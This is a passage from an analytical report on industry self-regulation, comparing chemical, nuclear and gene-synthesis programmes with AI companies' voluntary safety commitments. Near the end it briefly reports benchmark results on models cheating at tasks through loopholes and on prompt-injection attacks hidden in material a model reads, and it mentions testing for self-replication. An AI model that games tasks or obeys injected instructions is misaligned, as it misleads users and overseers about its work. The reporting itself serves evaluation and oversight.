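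The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90 per cent and when it was 60, though they had predicted safer play at 90. Each person's attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe choices either, but the rival's last move did. For someone who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

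The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. The researchers looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect. The players also had no rule to follow and could not talk to or punish each other, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it did not test whether a pact would stop it.

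In *Humans Are More Diverse*, AI models played the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, while the averages for seven models ran from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. These models are poor stand-ins for companies. In a test of whether it understood the game, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the executive in charge. When GPT-5-nano led a race with three to five players, it chose unsafe development 6 per cent of the time if the executive's description came from the cautious end of the scale and 63 per cent of the time if it came from the risk-taking end.

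## The record of self-regulation in other industries

Companies in several industries have operated under common rules for decades, with far more at stake than the small sums students could lose in these experiments. The chemical industry's record is the best documented. American law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare companies that signed the industry's rules with companies that didn't.

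### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public also blamed other chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

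The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada, before the Bhopal disaster. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces it to a one-page statement of policy that Canadian chemical producers wrote in 1979. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged Dow by the industry as a whole. A company judged this way gains little from being careful alone, so it has a reason to want its rivals to be careful too. Several producers still hesitated to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat the statement as the standard of proper care after an accident. In 1984, Bhopal and a bad opinion poll finally persuaded the Canadian association to make signing a condition of membership.

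The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. They covered emergencies, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution and customers' handling of products. These were a very pure form of conduct rule, because they set out what a company should do and left the results to the company. The pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

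Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check required. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for this reason.

Supporters thought the programme could work anyway, because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers would absorb new values, and companies would learn from one another how to pollute less. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on similar pressures.

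### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox tested these hopes with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factory emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

They first had to add up very different chemicals. They counted 246 and weighted each by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules under federal law. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

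They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size with the formula E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where E* is the predicted emissions and s is the plant's size, measured by number of employees. They estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's score was positive if it emitted more than predicted and negative if it emitted less. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. This method avoids penalizing a company for being large or for working in a branch where emissions are normally high.

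On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

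The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, however, non-members began to improve faster, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, companies benefited from signing partly because it deflected scrutiny.

Their models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement between companies, and the codes also covered issues other than toxic emissions. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, making them look dirtier than they were.

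### Which companies join

King and Lenox also found that companies were more likely to join if they polluted more than others in their branch, or were in a dirtier branch. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people its maker least wants. Health insurance sold to everyone at one price appeals most to those who expect to be ill. Similarly, a safety pledge that earns public trust without inspection is most useful to a company with something to hide. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a company joins, if the protection of membership makes it less careful.

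Adverse selection also makes a programme hard to judge. Suppose ten dirty companies join and ten clean ones stay out. If the members still pollute more five years later, the programme may have failed, or it may have helped companies that would otherwise have done even worse. A programme can also get credit for improvements that would have happened without it, if the companies that join were already planning to install cleaner equipment.

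In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They needed a factor that would push a company into the programme without directly changing a particular plant's emissions. Since a company usually joined with all its plants at once, they used the circumstances of its other plants. In their example, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey makes joining more attractive for the whole company but does not directly cause Dow to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then does better or worse than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a more likely cause than the kind of company that joins. For companies with a single plant, they used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care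 existed.

In an early draft, the uncorrected figures showed members' plants emitting about 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. The correction reduced the gap to 3 to 5 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution had apparently been joining, which made the programme look worse in the uncorrected comparison. In the final version, published in 2013 with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Plants in that sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of cuts.

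The change between the two versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure. The method also assumes that when a company learns to cut pollution at one plant, doing so at its other plants does not become much cheaper. Statistical tests did not detect a problem, but the assumption seems doubtful for a large chemical company with its own engineers. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and neither did King and Lenox.

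The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, though the paper valued even that at $180 million a year in avoided losses. The larger estimate is hard to take literally. The same method gives a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants for a narrower category, accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes. This exceeds the reduction in all accidents, so the two figures can both be right only if other accidents became more common.

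If the programme did prevent accidents but failed to cut pollution, this is probably because the two harms fall on different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to use whatever the codes taught them about preventing explosions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would follow a rule about protecting its models from theft more readily than one about preventing harm to strangers.

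Responsible Care also seems to have achieved its founders' main goal. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed the programme. King and Lenox compared the industry's reputation to a common resource such as a fishery. They noted, however, that overfishing leaves fewer fish whatever people think, while a trade association can protect a reputation by changing perceptions without reducing emissions. The members therefore shared the goal of public trust, but they could pursue it without running cleaner plants.

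### Adding outside certification

In 2002, the association announced a reform that required each member to hire independent, accredited auditors to examine its headquarters and some of its plants. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

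King believed the reforms had helped. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that after some initial resistance, the association responded constructively to his research with Lenox by changing the programme's leadership and introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He adds that his later research suggested a positive effect. But the article he cites appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it could hardly have measured certification's effect.

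Researchers with later data found no improvement. In the finished version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants over the same years, and found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

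The auditors were checking management systems, so these results don't show that outside checks are useless. Such an audit establishes that a company has a procedure for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the company still chooses the goals. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that in the voluntary reviews available to members before the reform, a reviewer would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents without judging whether the plan would work.

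Government rules also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. By then, an auditor who confirmed that a company was following the original codes was mostly confirming that it did what the law already required.

An AI company could pass an audit of this kind by showing that it had a testing policy, a committee and a schedule of reviews. To find out whether the tests were any good, an auditor would need to see how staff designed them and what happened when a model failed. Embedded evaluators might be able to do that if the rule required something more definite than a procedure.

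### Programmes that expelled members

Nash compares American trade associations by how closely they monitor their members and what they do to those that fall short. Of the thousands of national associations, only about seven had an environmental code. The public distrusted most of the industries that wrote one. The textile makers' code was an exception, since its founders wanted to impress customers such as clothing brands. Participation was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part.

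Chemical distributors, which sell and deliver the manufacturers' products, had the strictest code. Their association suspended several companies for missing a self-assessment deadline in 1992. In 1995 it expelled three that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and it later expelled nine that refused an on-site inspection. It did not publish their names. All these companies lost their membership for avoiding checks, not for failing them. By April 2000 inspectors had examined more than 120 distributors and had told three to correct problems and pay for another inspection.

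The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that handled their chemicals, and the manufacturers' contracts let them inspect distributors freely. A distributor with many suppliers faced many different inspections, so a single demanding scheme saved it trouble. Suppliers could also drop distributors that did not meet their standards, and a handful of manufacturers in one group of 16 had done so. Nash suggests that codes may be most effective when large, well-known businesses enforce them on their trading partners. She had no data on whether the distributors' stricter code led to fewer spills.

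The AI equivalent would be a cloud company refusing to rent computing power to a developer, or a bank refusing to buy its models, unless the developer admitted inspectors. This would be a stronger penalty than expulsion from a club. But Google both rents out computing power and builds models, so a developer it turned away would suspect a commercial motive.

Canada's chemical producers' association required external verification under its Responsible Care programme from 1994, and it once asked a company to leave for neglecting the programme's public outreach. Its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues credit Responsible Care only in part, because government targets and reporting rules also contributed, but they report wide agreement that the programme helped ensure that every member made cuts, rather than just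 a few leaders. The association represented more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were few outsiders to compare its members with.

A company that dislikes a penalty can usually resign from the programme that imposes it. Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a programme can survive this if enough large companies would lose more from its collapse than from letting free riders benefit without joining. In the chemical industry, the free riders tended to be small or to make few chemicals, so the public probably worried little about their absence. An AI testing rule meant to earn public trust might likewise survive without some companies, but a capability threshold is less likely to, because a single outsider could defeat its purpose by crossing it.

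Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can use an organisation's existing sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement through deterrence. A shared promise is therefore least reliable from the companies whose conduct most needs to change. Frontier AI developers have such short records that outsiders may struggle to identify these companies.

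### The nuclear institute

Defenders of self-regulation usually point to nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the American utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities, rates it, and shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives. A poor rating can affect a utility's insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed that a serious accident at any plant would harm them all.

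According to King and Lenox, Rees thought the institute had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The utilities could therefore expose a member to a severe penalty without imposing it themselves.

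The belief in a shared fate cannot explain the institute's success by itself, because chemical companies held the same belief and said so constantly. King and Lenox point to differences between the two industries. There were even fewer nuclear utilities than members of Responsible Care, regulation had reduced competition between the utilities, and the commission acted as an outside auditor and a source of penalties.

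The utilities did not need the same ultimate goals either. Some belonged to shareholders and others to governments, but they shared the narrow purpose of preventing another accident. Unlike the chemical companies, they could not easily achieve their purpose through public relations, since a reactor with badly trained operators is dangerous whatever the public thinks of it.

It is hard to say how much safer the institute made the plants. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the end of the 1990s than in 1980, but the commission had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had gained years of experience. Every utility with a reactor belonged to the institute, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general problem in concentrated industries, where almost every company tends to adopt a programme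 at the same time.

Because serious accidents are rare, it is even harder to tell whether an industry's rules are working. If each of 100 reactors had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the industry would still have about a 37 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A decade without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the developers' rules were working.

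### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to AI misuse, because a customer could use their product to build a pathogen. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol. Members compare the sequences a customer orders with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have most of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

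The remaining capacity matters because a customer whom one company turns away can try another that does not screen. The customer can also order short fragments and join them, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Members pay for the checks and lose some orders, while a competitor outside the consortium avoids both costs. For most of the consortium's existence, American law did not require companies to screen.

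The protocol shows that competitors can agree on a fairly specific rule against misuse and apply it to paying customers, though nobody can say how many attacks it has prevented, since someone who gives up after a refusal leaves little trace. These competitors had an advantage that AI developers lack, because a computer can search for the known sequences of known pathogens. A request for an AI model's help with a network's security may look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker.

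### How closely these industries resemble AI

| Programme | Shared end | Outside check | Penalty | State pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the US, before 2005 | Public trust in the industry | Voluntary reviews only | Expulsion, never used | Threat of new regulation | No overall cut in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care in the US, from 2005 | Public trust in the industry | Compulsory audits of management systems | Certification required for membership | Laws covering most original activities | No detectable further effect |
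| Responsible Care in Canada | Public trust in the industry | External verification from 1994 | One company asked to leave | Threat of new regulation | Emissions fell 63%; cause unclear |
| Chemical distributors' code | Keeping suppliers' business | Compulsory inspections on site | Twelve expulsions by 2000 | Less important than suppliers | Not measured |
| Nuclear institute | Preventing another accident | Inspectors from the institute and other utilities | Peer pressure, insurance, report to the regulator | Regulator able to close a plant | Probably safer; cause disputed |
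| Gene-synthesis protocol | Preventing misuse of DNA | Little; companies screen their own orders | Loss of membership at most | Mostly guidance | Unknown |

None of these programmes required its members to agree on their industry's ultimate purpose. The two American versions of Responsible Care suggest that a shared interest in reputation is a poor substitute for penalties. Penalties also made a large difference in laboratory experiments. The table cannot show which feature matters most, because it has too few cases and the nuclear institute had nearly all the helpful features.

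AI developers most resemble the chemical companies in how they compete and in how readily the public blames all of them for one company's mistake, but they are harder to study. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American plants already had to report their emissions, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no comparable public record of near misses or skipped tests, so a pact between them could fail in the same way for years before anyone could prove it.

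Frontier developers are closer to the nuclear utilities in number and in the size of the disaster they fear. But no American agency licenses their models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the utilities competed much less. Each utility served its own territory, so one in Ohio could tell one in Georgia how to keep a valve from sticking without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and if one shares a lesson about making models reliable, it may also help the other build a better product.

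Competition would also make it harder for developers to inspect one another. When the nuclear institute reported a plant to the commission, the other utilities had little to gain from a shutdown, so the commission could trust the report. If Anthropic's engineers reported that an OpenAI model was unsafe, they might be right, but Anthropic would profit from delaying the model. King and Lenox concluded that well-informed people from outside the industry should judge the members, partly so that no company can use the penalties against a rival.

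## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Anyone checking whether AI developers have kept their promises has to rely mostly on what the developers choose to publish. The promises themselves are easier to compare because their texts are public.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set them out, the companies promised to:

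1. have staff and outsiders attack their systems to look for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark sound and images made by AI so that people can recognise them;
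6. publish each system's capabilities, limits and proper uses;
7. study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. support the use of AI on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The first six commitments are fairly clear conduct rules, and the seventh is a loose one. The eighth is close to a statement of what AI is for, but companies could easily accept it because each could pick its own challenge.

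The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders might have had no obligations under it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that point. Each company chose its own thresholds, so the limits could differ from one company to another.

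In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their systems can do, and study the risks of advanced AI. Much of this resembles what American companies have promised. DeepSeek and Anthropic, for example, have accepted several of the same rules, although they describe their purposes very differently.

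### Where the safety frameworks agree

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for nine elements in each.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | In xAI's framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Yes |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | Yes |
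| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. Zuckerberg argues against restricting capabilities to prevent misuse, yet Meta said in its framework that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. People who disagree this much about the purpose of safety can evidently endorse similar documents.

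These four companies and xAI also covered biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Their coverage varied more for harms a model might cause without a criminal's help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered AI that automates AI research, while Google DeepMind and xAI covered misalignment or loss of control. Meta's framework covered neither when METR compared them, but Meta has since added provisions on loss of control.

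The same element can also mean different things in different frameworks. OpenAI's high threshold for biological and chemical risk depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model can teach a novice to make a known toxin, and a rival's free model already does this equally well. If the new model were OpenAI's, it would be over the threshold, since nobody had such a tool in 2021. If it were Meta's, the company could argue that it was under, because the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. On that reading, Meta's rule loosens whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. This resembles the dispute between Northgate and Fielding, except that here each company has written its own reading into its framework.

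### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). The published paper gives the average score as 54 per cent in its summary and 53.3 per cent in its results, and a longer version gives 52 per cent.

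The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, probably because of inconsistent scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company. In the longer version, Palantir's own table shows all three points for this commitment, awarded by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the summary shows none. Those three points, out of a possible 48 across the sixteen companies, would account for the whole difference.

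One of those three points was for having "a robust insider threat detection program", a way to notice when an employee tries to steal or leak a model. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has such a programme. Amazon did not, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that applied to Nova, its main family of models. OpenAI did not get the point either. The source listed beside its score is an article headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that OpenAI was at least building such a programme, but a press report could not earn a point.

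A zero here means that a company had not published enough, though it may still have had a programme. OpenAI could have raised its total from 83 to 87 per cent by adding a paragraph to its website, without changing its security. It might have had good reason not to, since a detailed account of how a company catches thieves could help them avoid being caught. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

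Other points were easy to get. Fourteen companies received full credit for marking AI-made sound and images, many of them because their models produce neither. Palantir earned four of its eleven points this way. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Every company also got a point for describing what its models can do, which companies also do to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the one for helping citizens understand AI.

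The two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of the items before discussion. They would have agreed on about half by chance, because companies earned about half the points. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. One promise was to protect children, for example, and Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

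### The record on the Seoul deadline

Checking the Seoul promise takes less judgement, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. The twelve companies that METR lists as having published one include ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Some of them may have published documents that METR did not count. But well over a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June of that year, still advised Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework, and noted that Z.ai had none.

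Three of the ten companies would have complied even without making the commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed. Of the thirteen signatories that had not done so, seven were on METR's list by the end of 2025.

Most of those seven, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the weeks around the Paris summit. The deadline probably made a difference, since so many companies are unlikely to have picked the same month by chance. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what AI companies did, though it concerns only whether they published a document. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. It promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

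A company can publish a framework that does little to restrain it. METR listed xAI's framework among the nine that set conditions for halting deployment. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, so they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". These findings could both be right, because METR recorded whether an element was present, while the reviewers judged whether it would work. xAI itself says only that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures it describes.

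### Grading safety as a whole

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies on more than whether they keep their promises. For its July 2026 assessment, seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the Institute published only the average grades.

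| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
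| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The reviewers complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, for example, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

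The five companies that answered the Institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade directly. Taking part in the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers fill gaps that reviewers might otherwise hold against the company.

Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute itself, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Zuckerberg wants everyone to have superintelligence soon, so he could hardly sign it, however carefully Meta tested its models. The grade for existential safety likewise depends partly on a company's strategy for a danger that some companies think remote. The overall grade therefore partly measures agreement with the Institute about where AI should go. That may be sensible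 to grade, but it makes the overall grade a poor test of whether companies with different goals keep the same rules. The grade for safety frameworks is a better test, and on it Meta is only one step behind Google DeepMind.

The panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", citing a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's model, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the panel marked Anthropic down for a possible use of its model that the company's own rules allowed.

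eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. A newer project by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, does measure how models behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it covers 17 benchmarks, including one for cheating, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1 per cent. The figure was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

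Google DeepMind did far better on a different benchmark, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3 per cent of the time, the best result of any model, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. So a company can rank near the top or the bottom depending on the model and the test. Cheating by a model is not evidence that its maker broke a promise, because none of the shared commitments limits cheating. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

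### The election accord

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, about twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and others joined later. The accord covered content that people made with the signatories' tools or spread on their platforms, such as a faked recording of a candidate. Its purpose was narrow enough for companies with very different businesses to share, and it came with a date by which outsiders could ask what the signatories had done.

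In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories what progress they had made on each numbered commitment. It told them that it would use their replies and earlier statements to judge whether they had fulfilled the commitments. Its review therefore depended on what companies said about themselves, as the scoring by Wang and colleagues did.

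Several replies gave little detail. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, answered within hours by pointing to an update it had already published. Arm, which designs chips, said it was still working on standards for tracing where digital content comes from. Amazon's statement, which Schrantz (2025) sent on its behalf, described the invisible watermarks in its image and video models and its general safety work, but didn't address the commitments one by one. These answers don't suggest bad faith, but it is hard to tell from them what any of these companies did because it had signed.

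Google's reply was more specific. Google said it had restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer and now required advertisers to disclose digitally altered material in election advertisements. Outsiders could check both claims. Google also went through the White House commitments and described them as building on work it had started in 2014. For two of them, it offered newer promises as evidence that it had kept the old ones. It listed its signature of the Seoul commitments under the promise to share information about risks, and the election accord under the promise to mark AI-made content.

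Even a full set of replies could not show whether the accord protected voters. If few faked recordings spread in 2024, the signatories may have stopped others from spreading, or few people may have tried to spread any.

### Disputed cases

Companies and their critics often agree on what happened but not on whether it broke a promise. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it had no specific test for this but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a precursor. This is scientifically reasonable, since a model that cannot break into a computer will find it harder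 to spread, but it is a weak reading of the promise because the text named self-replication and hacking separately.

Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the scheme, which predates Stein-Perlman's complaint, so a later change in the rules doesn't explain the difference. If careful outsiders disagree about whether a company has kept a promise this simple, its competitors can hardly be sure either. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded so vaguely that a scheme excluding many problems with models would arguably comply.

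Some disputes are about how much time companies spend on testing. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into a single week, and Transformer quotes a whistleblower as saying that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. The White House promise required testing but did not specify how long it should take, so a week may have satisfied it.

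Reports on new models have caused similar arguments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its public account of the model's tests, until some weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a report and said that none was due because the model was not at the frontier. Both companies relied on definitions that they could largely set themselves. Calling the March release of Gemini experimental did not change the risks to the public using it.

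Wang and colleagues found companies giving themselves too much credit for useful actions that were not quite what they had promised. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments, but publishing was a separate promise. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

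### What a high score can show

A company that publishes evidence of a practice probably has that practice in some form, because employees could expose an outright lie. A high score is therefore more reliable than a low one. But the evidence usually shows only that a practice exists, not how well it works. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, an American digital-rights group, told Transformer that even when companies claimed to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. Auditors of the chemical companies had a similar problem.

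A high score also doesn't show that signing changed a company's behavior, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

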